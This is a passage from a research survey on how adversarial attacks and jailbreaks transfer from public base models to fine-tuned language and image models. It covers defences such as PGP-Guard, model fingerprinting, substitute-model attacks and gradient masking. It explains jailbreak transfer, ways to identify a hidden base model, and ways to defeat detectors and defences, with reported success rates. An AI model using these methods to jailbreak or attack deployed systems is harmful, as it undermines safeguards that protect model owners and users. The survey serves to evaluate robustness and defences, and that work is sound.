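With 100 requests per model, each success rate can easily be off by four or five points, so only the effect of RLHF is clear. RLHF lowered the rate for all eight models, by 5 to 13 points, but most of the jailbreaks still worked. LoRA changed only about 0.06% of the weights in Llama-2-7B, yet the attack transferred only slightly better to LoRA models than to fully fine-tuned ones. Zheng and colleagues found a similarly small gap for image models under their strongest attack.

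The small gap may also mean that the full fine-tuning was mild. It consisted of one pass through each dataset with small steps, and the resulting models still refused nearly all harmful requests made without a jailbreak. In further tests on Llama-2-7B, using more passes and other step sizes did not systematically change the transfer rate. These tests used the same instruction dataset, however, so they don't show what would happen if an organisation trained a model on a large body of text in another language.

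Attacks still transferred when the base model was larger. Transfer rates were 58–85% for base models with 1.1 to 3 billion weights and 52–64% for two with 70 billion. The researchers fine-tuned the largest models with LoRA and acknowledge that full fine-tuning might give a different result at that size.

### A secret change before fine-tuning

Tan and colleagues also tested a defence called PGP-Guard. Before fine-tuning, the organisation reorders some of the base model's internal units and rescales parts of its attention layers, which combine information from different words. It makes compensating changes elsewhere so that the transformed model gives exactly the same outputs as the original. The organisation then fine-tunes this model and keeps the transformation secret.

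With the defence, the selected attack's transfer rate fell from 75.8% to 28.0% for Llama-3-8B, and the average over the eight families fell from 75.9% to 26.1%. The best existing defence, which alters internal representations linked to harmful output, left the average at 58.6%. The models remained about as useful. Accuracy on school mathematics was 29.3% with the defence and 28.3% without it, while the share of valid programs dropped by three to four percentage points on the two programming tasks.

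The researchers attribute this to the attacker no longer knowing the internal representation the target started from. But because the transformation leaves the outputs unchanged, the selected attack would still succeed on 96% of requests to the transformed Llama-3-8B before fine-tuning. Any protection must therefore arise during fine-tuning.

Reordering alone is unlikely to provide it, because with standard training methods, reordering the units before fine-tuning gives the same model as reordering them afterwards, apart from random variation. Rescaling is different because it changes how far each training step effectively moves the affected weights. That change may cause the drop, and testing each operation separately would show whether it does.

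There is also little evidence that the defence withstands an *adaptive attack*, one designed with knowledge of the defence. The researchers simulated an attacker who guesses the secret transformation at random, uses the guess to fine-tune a surrogate model, and attacks through it. They made ten guesses for each of three base models and kept the best result for each task. These best results averaged 29.9%. They argue that a more systematic search would need the protected weights, which the attacker doesn't have.

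Random guessing is a weak adaptive attack, and the researchers report no white-box attack on the protected models. The 28.0% is therefore evidence that attacks transfer less well from the base model, but it does not show that the protected models are harder to jailbreak. It is also more than twice the 12.4% that the standard attack achieved against models with no defence.

### Jailbreaks from unrelated language models

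An attacker may not need the model that the target was fine-tuned from. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard attack that Tan and colleagues later used. Zou, Wang and colleagues built jailbreaks on small open models and reported success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude. The models are now outdated, but the paper led many people to believe that such jailbreaks work on almost any language model.

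Zou and colleagues suggested that the GPT models might have been easier targets because Vicuna, one of the open models, had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. If so, even this well-known case of attacks transferring between separate models depended partly on a relationship between them.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the attack on 13 open models and found that it transferred inconsistently. Prompts built on Llama-2-7B-Chat failed on Llama-2-13B-Chat, and vice versa. On average, jailbreaks built on the surrogates that Zou and colleagues had used did not change the share of requests that received a harmful answer from three of the models, including Llama-2-7B-Chat. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

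Meade and colleagues also described models trained on human preferences as extremely hard to jailbreak. When they attacked Llama-2-13B-Chat directly, the share of harmful answers rose by only 4 percentage points on average. A year later, the selected attack in *One Leak Away* succeeded on 82% of requests to the same model. The studies used different judges, and Meade and colleagues looked for a single text that would work on many requests, which is harder than attacking each request separately. Still, the earlier result was due more to a weak attack than to a robust model. Meade and colleagues warned that better jailbreaks might exist.

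Tan and colleagues also tried the selected attack using base models that the targets did not come from. The target's own base was usually the best surrogate, but many mismatched pairs had transfer rates above 60%. Jailbreaks built on Qwen-7B worked better on fine-tuned DeepSeek models than on Qwen-7B's own descendants. Llama-2-13B was a poor surrogate, with an average transfer rate of about 37% on models from other families. Sharing a base helps the attacker, but keeping the base secret gives limited protection when strong jailbreaks transfer between families.

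### Image jailbreaks need a closer match

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested image jailbreaks on more than 40 open language models that also accept images. The images always worked on the models they were built for but had little or no effect on other models. This was true even when the models shared an image encoder or a language model, and when one image was built on eight models at once.

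In one study, attacks transferred only between near-identical models, and only partially. Four models started from the same weights, including the randomly initialised part that connects the image encoder to the language model, and trained on overlapping data. An image built to attack one of them raised the score for harmful and helpful answers on the others from about 15% to 40–60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model it was built for.

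Further training weakened the effect. The researchers built an attack image using a model that had completed one pass through its training data, then tried it on later versions of that model. After three passes, the score was about 40%, compared with roughly 30% without the attack. The image did not transfer to another model that started from the same weights but was trained in two stages, with the connecting part trained first.

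This is stronger evidence than Tan and colleagues' results are that more training can block an attack built on an earlier version. However, it is weak evidence of robustness, because Schaeffer and colleagues' direct attacks succeeded on every model they tried. When they built an image using eight close relatives of the target, the score came near its maximum for every target except the two-stage model. An attacker who could produce enough close relatives might therefore overcome the effect of further training, though this would be harder without knowing the target's data or training schedule.

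### Similarity as a predictor

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tried to measure how closely related two models need to be. They gave each of 20 open models the same 10,000 harmless instructions. For each instruction, they found the 100 others that the model represented most similarly. If $G$ and $G'$ are the sets of neighbour pairs in two models, their similarity is

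$$m = \frac{|G \cap G'|}{|G \cup G'|}$$

If the models agree on 60 of every 100 neighbours, the similarity is 60/140, or 0.43. Rotating a model's internal values does not change the similarity, so the measure can compare models that use different coordinates. In this respect it suits jailbreaks made of ordinary text, which Gupta and colleagues note can transfer between such models.

The researchers then applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and collected ten answers from every model to each of the 10,329 resulting prompts. For each pair of models, they measured how well a jailbreak's *strength* on one, the source, predicted its success on the other, the target. Strength was the jailbreak's average score on the source, and a jailbreak succeeded if at least one of the target's ten answers scored above half the maximum.

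The prediction score measures whether the jailbreaks that worked on the target were also the stronger ones on the source. It can be high even if only a few jailbreaks succeeded, so it is not a transfer rate. No highly similar pair of models had a low score, but some dissimilar pairs had high scores, so low similarity does not guarantee safety. The relationship between similarity and prediction score was stronger among models with at least 14 billion weights.

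To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues made three pairs of models more alike by training one model in each pair to imitate the other's answers to harmless requests. In one pair, this raised similarity from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 to 59 shared neighbours in every 100. In all three pairs, jailbreaks built on the imitating model then transferred better to the model it had imitated.

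This supports a causal role for similarity, but the training also made the models' answers more alike, so the effect can't be attributed to internal representations alone. None of the 20 models was a private model derived from another. A lightly fine-tuned model is probably more similar to its base than most of these models were to each other, so one would expect the high transfer rates in *One Leak Away*.

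### Fine-tuning can weaken refusals without an attack

A fine-tuned model may also start to answer harmful requests that contain no jailbreak. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that an organisation can cause this unintentionally by training a model on ordinary, harmless data. The datasets that caused the problem included Alpaca and Dolly, the two general instruction datasets that Tan and colleagues later used.

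Later work confirms the risk. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that certain harmless examples do far more damage than the rest. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) examines when training a model to answer harmless requests it used to refuse also makes it more likely to answer harmful ones. An organisation therefore can't rule out the problem by checking its training data for harmful content.

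Fine-tuning does not always weaken refusals. Tan and colleagues' models still refused nearly all plain harmful requests after fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly. The mild training or the choice of base models may explain why this differs from Qi and colleagues' result. When refusals do weaken, the specialised model is less safe than its base, even if every jailbreak built on the base fails against it.

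Weaker refusals can also inflate a transfer rate. Suppose a fine-tuned model gives harmful answers to 20% of plain requests and to 30% of the same requests with a jailbreak from the base model. The jailbreak adds only 10 percentage points, so reporting 30% transfer would overstate its effect. Meade and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the rate without the attack. The correction would change little in *One Leak Away*, because the rate without an attack was close to zero.

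An organisation can try to preserve refusals by adding examples of refused harmful requests to its training data. When Tan and colleagues added 1,000 such examples, one of several defences they compared, the selected attack still transferred in 68.0% of cases for Llama-3-8B, down from 75.8%. Meade and colleagues likewise found that models taught to refuse only through supervised fine-tuning were highly vulnerable to jailbreaks. One of these models, trained on answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat, had given harmful answers to only 0.2% of plain requests on average across five tests.

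## Attackers who identify, imitate or query the specialised model

Resistance to attacks built on the base model protects only against the weakest attacker who knows the base, one who sends inputs prepared in advance and learns nothing from the target's answers. Anyone who can query the specialised model can use its answers to work out which base it came from, train a surrogate that resembles it more closely than the base does, or adjust an attack that almost worked.

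In the linear example, the attack from the base narrowly failed, leaving the target's score just above zero at 0.04. An attacker who can see the score doesn't need a better surrogate. They can add a step of 0.2 at right angles to the base's gradient, then shrink the whole perturbation back to the budget of 0.6. Stepping one way gives a score of 0.32, and stepping the other way gives −0.14, which fools the target. Two queries are enough because, in two dimensions, only one line runs at right angles to the gradient. A photograph has far more dimensions, so the attacker needs a way to choose among the possible directions.

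### Finding out which base the owner used

An owner may try to hide which public model a specialised model came from. An attacker could try to identify it with *model fingerprinting*, which tests whether one model derives from another by looking for traits that survive further training. Researchers developed the method mainly to catch people who copy models without permission.

Many fingerprints compare weights. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) reports nearly identical statistics in the attention layers of Llama-3.1-70B and one of its fine-tuned versions, but advises caution with small models, whose statistics may match by coincidence. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) reports that existing comparisons of weights often fail to tell related models apart. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the internal directions linked to refusals, and only proposes a way to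 do without the weights. These methods matter little to an outside attacker, who lacks the target's weights. An attacker who had them would run a white-box attack and wouldn't need to know the base.

An outsider has to rely on the target's answers, which vary more than its weights do. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) cites a comparison in which fingerprints based on answers were less reliable, and concludes that inferring a model's lineage this way "remains challenging". Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report better results in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*. They optimise prompts until a base model consistently favours certain words over others, then check whether the suspect model favours the same words. In tests on five base models and about 700 fine-tuned or quantised versions, the method identified most descendants and almost never mistook an unrelated model for one.

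That method needs a candidate base to test, but an attacker can download the plausible ones and try each. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) aims to recover a whole family tree, including which model is the parent of which, without the owners' cooperation. Keeping the base secret therefore seems to offer less protection than it used to, at least for language models.

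### Transfer as evidence of descent

Adversarial examples can serve as fingerprints themselves. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, looked for inputs that fool a model and its descendants but not models that other people trained independently for the same task. They call such inputs *conferrable* and score them by

$$\mathrm{Confer}(x) = T_D(x)\,\left(1 - T_R(x)\right)$$

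where $T_D$ is the share of descendants that give a particular wrong answer and $T_R$ is the share of independent models that give the same one. An input that fools everything scores 0, and so does one that fools only the original.

To find high-scoring inputs, they used CIFAR-10 to train 18 descendants on the original model's answers and 18 independent models on the correct labels, then optimised each image against all 36 models at once. The owner sends the resulting images to a suspect model and counts how often it gives the expected wrong answer.

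With a perturbation budget of 0.01, unseen descendants gave the expected answer 85% of the time and independent models 42%. With a budget of 0.15, the rates rose to 98% and 75%. Larger perturbations transferred better to both groups, so they were less useful for telling descendants from independent models. On a small set of unseen models, the test ranked every descendant above every independent model. An earlier fingerprint, IPGuard, did little better than chance, scoring 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

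The fingerprint survived four kinds of fine-tuning, as well as pruning that left the model accurate enough to be useful. Adversarial training from scratch removed it, and the resulting models gave the expected answer only 15% of the time at a budget of 0.025. Taking a network pre-trained on other images and training it on the original model's answers to CIFAR-10 images also removed the fingerprint. Lukas and colleagues suggest that such a network learns the task too quickly to pick up the original's peculiarities.

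An attacker could use the same test to identify a target's base model, by building conferrable images on each candidate base and sending them to the target. At the rates above, 20 images would produce the expected wrong answer about 17 times on a descendant and about 8 times on an unrelated model. But the study compared only models with the same labels. A specialised model with new labels can't give the expected wrong answer, so the attacker would need another sign of descent, which the study didn't test.

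The fingerprint also reveals a lack of robustness, because an image that reliably identifies the descendants of a base model is an adversarial image that works on them. Any model that this test identifies therefore already has the weakness the attacker is looking for.

### Training a substitute on the target's answers

An attacker can also build a surrogate that imitates the target, often called a *substitute*. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed that this is possible without the target's weights, its training data or its confidence scores. Their method works as follows:

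1. Collect a small set of inputs, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Send them to the target and record the label it gives to each.
3. Train the substitute on these labels.
4. For each image $x$, make a new one by moving every pixel a small step $\lambda$ in the direction that most changes the substitute's score for the target's label.
5. Add the new images to the set and repeat from step 2.
6. Build adversarial inputs on the substitute and send them to the target.

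The fourth step doubles the set each time. The attacker picks images where the substitute's output changes quickly, so the target's answers help locate the boundaries between classes. Random noise didn't work as a source of new images.

The first target was a digit classifier that the company MetaMind had trained automatically from MNIST images the researchers uploaded. It returned only labels. The researchers trained one substitute on a set that started with 150 MNIST test images, and the target misclassified 84.2% of the adversarial images it produced. The training set for a second substitute started with 100 digits that the researchers had drawn with a laptop trackpad and grew to 6,400 images after six rounds of doubling. The target misclassified 78.7% of the second substitute's adversarial images.

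They then attacked classifiers that Amazon and Google had trained on the same digits, using neural networks and logistic regression (a simple linear method) as substitutes. The table gives the targets' error rates.

| Queries used to train the substitute | Amazon, neural network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, neural network | Google, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.4% | 96.2% | 84.5% | 88.9% |
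| 2,000, with query-saving | 95.7% | 95.8% | 91.6% | 97.7% |
| 6,400 | 96.8% | 96.4% | 97.2% | 92.1% |

The query-saving version stops doubling the set of images after three rounds and instead extends a random 400 images each round. It also occasionally reverses the direction of the steps, which made the substitutes more accurate.

These rates cover 10,000 test images, including the roughly 5% (MetaMind) or 8% (Amazon and Google) that the targets misclassified without an attack. The budget was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is very large for most other kinds of image. Amazon's model was a logistic regression, which helps explain why the simplest substitute did so well against it.

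The substitute can be a different kind of model from the target. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) used a logistic regression to create adversarial digits. A support vector machine misclassified 91.4% of them, and a decision tree misclassified 87.4%. Their neural network was harder to fool, misclassifying at most 38% of the adversarial digits created with any of the models.

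### How good the substitute has to be

Attacks seem to transfer better from more accurate substitutes, but the evidence for this comes from only nine substitutes for one target. In the results Papernot, Jha and colleagues give for digits, the correlation between accuracy and transfer rate across nine substitutes with different architectures is 0.88. It is still about 0.81 without the substitute that had the same architecture as the target. The most accurate substitute, at 83%, had a transfer rate of 76%, while the three least accurate, at 69–71%, had rates of 43–54%. The paper itself concluded that accuracy has no strong connection with transfer, based on three substitutes for a traffic-sign classifier, where attacks from the least accurate transferred about as well as those from the others.

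An attacker who knows the base can fine-tune it on the target's answers, or on similar data, instead of training a substitute from scratch, as Nafez and colleagues' stronger attacker does. The substitute then has the target's architecture and starts from the same weights, which makes it easier to match the target accurately. How much this helps depends on the attack. In the 352-model study, attacking the base's features usually worked better than attacking a fine-tuned surrogate, whereas the jailbreaks in *One Leak Away* transferred better when the attacker had more related fine-tuned models to learn from.

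The work on conferrable examples supports the idea that a substitute can inherit specific weaknesses from a model's answers alone. The descendants and the independent models in that study learned the same task from similar images and differed mainly in whose labels they learned from. Yet the descendants were about twice as likely to make the original's mistakes at the smallest budget. This is only indirect evidence, because those attacks were built on the original and tested on its descendants, while an attacker needs attacks built on a substitute to work on the original.

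*A Generative Approach to Surrogate-based Black-box Attacks* (2024) replaces the usual substitute classifier with a generative model, which learns a distribution of inputs and produces an adversarial example in a single attempt.

### Correcting an attack with a few queries

A surrogate's gradient is often roughly right, and the target's scores can show where it is wrong. The attack in *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto, 2022) steps along the surrogate's gradient, queries the target, and keeps the step if the target's loss has risen. If it hasn't, the attack tries the opposite direction. If that also fails, it tries gradients of random mixtures of the surrogate's class scores until one raises the loss, then returns to the ordinary gradient.

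The random mixtures reduce the number of directions the attack has to search. An image for Inception-v3, one of the targets, has 268,203 input values, but the surrogate has only 1,000 class scores, so the search can stay within the roughly 1,000 directions that affect the surrogate.

Lord and colleagues attacked 2,000 correctly classified photographs for each target model, using a separately trained ResNet-152 as the surrogate and at most 10,000 queries per photograph.

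| Target | Success with the surrogate's loss gradient only | Success with the random mixtures added | Median queries of the full attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 59% | 99.9% | 6 |
| ResNet-50 | 76% | 99.9% | 4 |
| Inception-v3 | 38% | 98.6% | 18 |

The version in the first column also checks each step with the target, so its success rates don't measure transfer alone. With four surrogates instead of one, this version succeeded on 99%, 97% and 80% of the images. An attack that fails with one surrogate may therefore need only a second surrogate or a few queries to succeed.

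This method needs a surrogate with suitable class labels. The attack in *Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black-Box Models* needs only the public model's features, so it can target a model with different labels. It finds the small changes to the image that move those features most. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the input, these changes are the directions $\delta$ of fixed length that maximise $\|J\delta\|$, which are the leading right singular vectors of $J$. The attack tries each direction forwards and backwards, and keeps a step if it lowers the target's probability for the correct class.

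They compared this with SimBA-DCT, which searches along smooth wave patterns and uses no surrogate. The table gives the average number of queries per attacked image, including images where the attack failed.

| Training data of surrogate and target | Without a surrogate | With the surrogate's features |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, then CIFAR-10 | 436 | 99 |
| ImageNet for both (target ResNet-50) | 933 | 518 |
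| ImageNet for both (target Inception-v3) | 2,169 | 1,356 |
| ImageNet, then 1,000 new classes from WebVision | 1,068 | 861 |

Success rates were similar, at 94% or more in every case. The saving was largest when the two datasets were closely related, but it was only 19% on WebVision, where the training data, labels and architecture all differed. On the two ImageNet targets, the attack with a surrogate also changed the images more, by 17% and 9% on average, so those savings are somewhat overstated. The counts can't be compared directly with those of Lord and colleagues, who allowed perturbations more than three times as large.

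Zhou and colleagues also measured how good the surrogate had to be, and found that a mediocre one was still useful but a poor one could be worse than none. They used an exact copy of a CIFAR-10 target as the surrogate and set a growing share of its weights to zero. Even with the intact copy, the attack needed 88 queries because it ignores the output layer. With 70% of the weights left, it needed 195, although the surrogate's features supported an accuracy of only 69%, compared with 89% for the intact copy. With 50% left, it needed 700, more than the 440 needed by the search without a surrogate.

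### What secrecy about the base is worth

None of those targets was fine-tuned from its surrogate. In *Cross-domain Cross-architecture Black-box Attacks on Fine-tuned Models with Transferred Evolutionary Strategies*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2022) attacked models fine-tuned from a public ImageNet classifier to recognise 65 kinds of household and office object. They compared an attacker who had the exact base model with one who had picked a public model of a different architecture, which is roughly what an attacker would have to do if the base were secret.

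The attack first trains a generator, a network that turns clean images into adversarial ones, against the public model. Starting from the generator's output, the attacker then uses the target's scores and the public model's gradient to adjust the generator's compact internal code for the image, rather than the pixels.

To compute that gradient, the attacker has to express the target's labels in terms of the public model's labels, and does so by averaging the public model's predictions over example images of each class. For "alarm clock", the result was 54% analog clock, 14% stopwatch and 8% wall clock, with the rest spread over other classes.

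The researchers allowed changes of up to 8/255 per pixel and up to 2,100 queries. They reported success as a share of all test images but attacked only those the target had classified correctly. The table gives their figures as shares of the correctly classified images, with average queries in brackets.

| Images in the target's task | Exact base, no queries | Exact base, with queries | Other architecture, no queries | Other architecture, with queries |
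|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 91% | 99% (68) | 29% | 96% (301) |
| Clip art | 21% | 64% (1,018) | 11% | 60% (1,157) |
| Product pictures | 94% | 99% (51) | 47% | 96% (227) |
| Ordinary photographs | 94% | 98% (73) | 44% | 95% (286) |

Without queries, attackers who used the wrong public model lost nearly half of their successes on clip art and at least half on the other three tasks. With queries, their success rate fell by only a few percentage points, though they needed about four times as many queries on every task except clip art. Clip art, which looks least like ImageNet photographs, was hard to attack even with the exact base model.

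Hiding the base model hindered attackers more when they wanted a specific wrong answer. On the art images, their success rate with queries fell from 89% to 51%, and the average number of queries rose from 373 to 1,512. Success also depended on which wrong model the attacker guessed. When the target was built from ResNet-50, the untargeted attack succeeded on 98% of the art images with that exact model, 90% with DenseNet-161 and 76% with VGG-16. All these public models were pre-trained on ImageNet, so an attacker who also guessed the pre-training data wrongly might do worse.

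Most of the efficiency came from the generator. When Zhang and colleagues searched over pixels without it, still guided by the gradient of the exact base model, the success rate on the art images fell to 72% and the average number of queries rose to 989.

### Rate limits and hidden confidence scores

A rate limit helps most against attacks that search without a surrogate model, which needed hundreds or thousands of queries per image in Zhou and colleagues' tests. It helps much less against an attacker with a good surrogate, since Lord and colleagues' attack succeeded on half of the images within 4 to 18 queries. Arakelyan and colleagues compared an attacker who had the base model with one who had ten queries, but a real attacker could have both.

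Substitute training gets around limits on queries per image in another way, because the attacker uses the queries before the attack begins. The 800 queries to Amazon's model were enough for 10,000 adversarial images. A cap on each customer's total queries would hinder the attacker more, although Papernot and colleagues point out that several accounts could share the work. More complex inputs require more queries. The team's traffic-sign attack started from 500 or 1,000 images, so six rounds of doubling would take 32,000 or 64,000 queries.

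Hiding the confidence scores makes it harder for an attacker to tell whether a step has helped. If a step lowers the score for the correct class from 0.9 to 0.6, the label stays the same, so an attacker who sees only labels learns almost nothing. The attacks by Lord, Zhou, Zhang and their colleagues all depend on scores. Searches that use only labels exist, but Lord and colleagues note that they need far more queries. Many speech recognisers and chatbots return only text, so the low query counts for image classifiers may not apply to them.

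Hiding a model's confidence scores doesn't stop an attacker from training a substitute for it. Amazon's service returned probabilities, but Papernot and colleagues trained their substitute using only the labels. Hiding scores and limiting the rate of queries also don't affect an attacker who builds the input entirely on a public model and sends it once. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, this kind of attack turned 11–47% of the targets' correct classifications into errors even when the public model's architecture differed from the target's.

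## When robustness is only apparent, and the tests that show it

A low transfer rate may mean that the target is hard to fool, but it may also result from a poor attack or badly counted results. A model has *apparent robustness* if it resists the attacks tried but fails under a stronger one with the same access and budget. This could happen to the target in the linear example that survived by 0.04. A tester can check for each of the usual causes.

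### The base model's output layer

An attack that raises the base model's loss is fitted to the base's output layer, which the target's owner may have replaced. To see whether this explains a low transfer rate, a tester can run a feature attack, which targets the base's internal features instead of its output, with the same inputs and budget. If success rises from 20% to 60%, for example, the features were vulnerable and the low rate was due to the choice of attack.

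A feature attack may itself move the features in a direction that the target ignores. Instead of pushing them away from their clean values, the attacker can pull them towards the features of a real input $x^*$ from another class. The attacker then minimises

$$\left\|\phi_b(x+\delta) - \phi_b(x^*)\right\|_2^2$$

within the budget. If the match is close and the target relies on these features, it will probably treat the altered input much as it treats $x^*$. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, used this idea to get past defences that try to detect adversarial inputs. They had the target's weights, but an attacker with only the base could match the base's features instead.

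### Attacks that stop too early

One of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues (2020) examined had been tested only with attacks of 20 to 40 steps, each run once. They note that repeating an attack from new starting points can often lower accuracy by 10% or more. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) ran each attack until it converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 steps. They argue that limiting an attacker's computing time makes little sense, because a model is no more robust if fooling it takes ten seconds instead of one.

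A tester can check whether the loss has stopped improving, restart the attack from several random points, and then raise the perturbation budget, which limits how much the attack may change the image. With an unlimited budget, the attacker can replace the whole image, so every classifier should fail on every input. If the attack still fails on a fifth of the inputs, it is faulty, and its success rate at small budgets can't be trusted either.

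The attack that does the most damage to the surrogate may not transfer best, as Ban and Dong found. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found that one-step attacks transferred better between their image classifiers than attacks with many steps. The 12.4% and 75.8% transfer rates in *One Leak Away* also came from different attacks on the same base model. A tester should therefore try several attacks and record, for each input, whether any of them worked. If three attacks each fool the model on a different 30% of the inputs, a table of averages lists 30% for each attack, but an attacker who can try all three succeeds on 90%.

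Even a well-run transfer attack can disprove only strong claims of robustness. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. Someone who claims 40% accuracy under attack already concedes that attackers succeed 60% of the time, so a transfer attack with a 45% success rate doesn't contradict the claim. Attacks built on the target's own base model often do better than this, but when they don't, they have the same limitation.

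### Gradient masking

A white-box attack may fail because the target masks its gradients, and that failure can make a low transfer rate look like real robustness. Attacks built on a surrogate that masks its gradients are weak against every model, so a low transfer rate may then have little to do with the target.

A transfer attack exposed one of the best-known cases of apparent robustness. Researchers had given Inception v3, an image classifier, a low-compute form of adversarial training that used only one-step attacks. It resisted such attacks well, and because attacks with more steps transferred poorly, the researchers expected it to resist transfer attacks too. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* tested this with a one-step attack that aims for the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability. The table gives error rates on 10,000 images. The attacks could change each pixel by at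 most 16/256.

| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | After one-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step, using the model's own gradient | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step, transferred from Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Small random step, then one step using the model's own gradient | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two steps, using the model's own gradient | 86.3% | 58.3% |

For the ordinary model, the transferred attack was weaker than the white-box attack, as expected. After adversarial training it was stronger, so the one-step white-box attack can't have found the worst inputs. The adversarially trained model got 22% of inputs wrong without any attack. The white-box attack added fewer than 5 percentage points to that error, while the transferred attack added about 14. Taking a small random step before computing the gradient increased the white-box attack's added error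 to about 43 points.

The training had made the loss surface sharply curved near each image, so the gradient there pointed in a poor direction for an attack. A check only for tiny gradients would have missed this masking, because the average gradient length was 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the ordinary model. A better sign was that one-step and multi-step attacks now perturbed images in nearly unrelated directions, with the average cosine similarity between their perturbations falling from 0.13 to 0.02.

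Attacks built on the adversarially trained model were also weaker against other models. They produced an error rate of 31.1% on Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for attacks built on the ordinary Inception v3. If a public base model was trained this way, attacks built on it could fail because its gradients are poor, and an organisation could mistake that failure for robustness in its own model. The organisation can check this quickly by building the attack on a different public model or by adding the random step, although the random step made attacks transfer less well in this study.

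### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, all presented as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on *obfuscated gradients*, the researchers' term for gradient masking that results from a defence's design. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partially, while staying within each defence's own threat model.

Some of these defences included steps with no usable gradient, so the researchers replaced those steps with smooth approximations, but only when computing the gradient. Other defences added randomness, so they averaged the gradients over many random draws. Others passed the input through such a long computation that the gradient vanished or exploded, so they rewrote the computation to let the attack bypass it.

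Thermometer encoding, a defence, replaced each pixel value with a row of yes-or-no answers to whether it was above 0.1, above 0.2, and so on. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy in its creators' white-box test. Adversarial images transferred from another model lowered this to 67%, which indicated that the white-box attack was failing. A white-box attack that replaced the yes-or-no steps with a smooth ramp lowered accuracy to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The transfer test had therefore exposed the masking, but it showed only about a quarter of the gap between claimed and actual accuracy.

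Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masking:

- One-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps.
- Attacks without the target's gradients do better than white-box attacks.
- An unlimited budget doesn't bring success to 100%.
- Random sampling finds adversarial inputs that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't increase success.

Any of these is a reason to distrust a result, but their absence proves little. The checklist came with a warning that it might not cover every case. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) complain that researchers had begun to treat it as a sufficient test anyway. They argue that defences which inject random noise into a network can pass the checklist and still owe their apparent robustness to masking.

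### Rough loss surfaces

Some defences are designed to mask gradients. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked in 2020, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept, so the loss jumps up and down.

A simple function shows why this stops a gradient attack without removing the weakness. Suppose the loss at distance $t$ along some direction is

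$$L(t) = t + 0.01 \sin(1000t)$$

The loss climbs steadily apart from a tiny ripple. But its slope is $1 + 10\cos(1000t)$, which swings between −9 and 11, so an attacker who follows the slope at a single point will go the wrong way nearly half of the time. The attacker can find the right direction by measuring the change in loss over a larger distance. Comparing the loss at points 0.1 to either side gives a difference of 0.2, which the ripple can change by at most 0.02.

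Tramèr and colleagues attacked the defence by estimating the average slope around the image from 20,000 random changes. The defence's reported accuracy under attack was 13.1% for an ordinary network and 50.0% for one with adversarial training. The new attack reduced these to 0% and 0.16%, so the defence had also removed the benefit of adversarial training.

The creators tested against transfer attacks from a separately trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest attack available without the target's gradients. Tramèr and colleagues disagree, because two networks with the same architecture can have very different internal representations. They make an exception for cases where the attacker can find a nearly identical model that is easier to attack. A public base model could be such a model if the specialised one differs little from it apart from masking its gradients.

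### Defences trained against one attack

A model can learn to resist the attack used in its training and remain vulnerable to others. In another experiment in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, a digit classifier trained against the one-step attack with a random start reached over 90% accuracy against that attack, but only 18% against 20 steps of PGD. The appropriate test is an adaptive attack designed after the defence is finished.

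An adaptive attack can also be too weak. All thirteen defences in the 2020 study came from papers at leading conferences, and almost all of those papers had included adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues still substantially lowered the accuracy of every defence using only known techniques. The researchers who proposed the defences had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without working out how to adapt it to their own.

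A common fault was a loss that didn't measure what the attacker wanted, so even a perfect search would have failed. For example, one detector rejected images whose class scores shifted suspiciously when it added random noise. Ordinary attacks left images either very close to a decision boundary, where noise easily changes the answer, or classified with abnormally high confidence. The detector could spot both, and its creators claimed it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues made each adversarial image's class scores match those of an ordinary image from another class. The detector caught 17% of these, and none once the attack also allowed for the noise.

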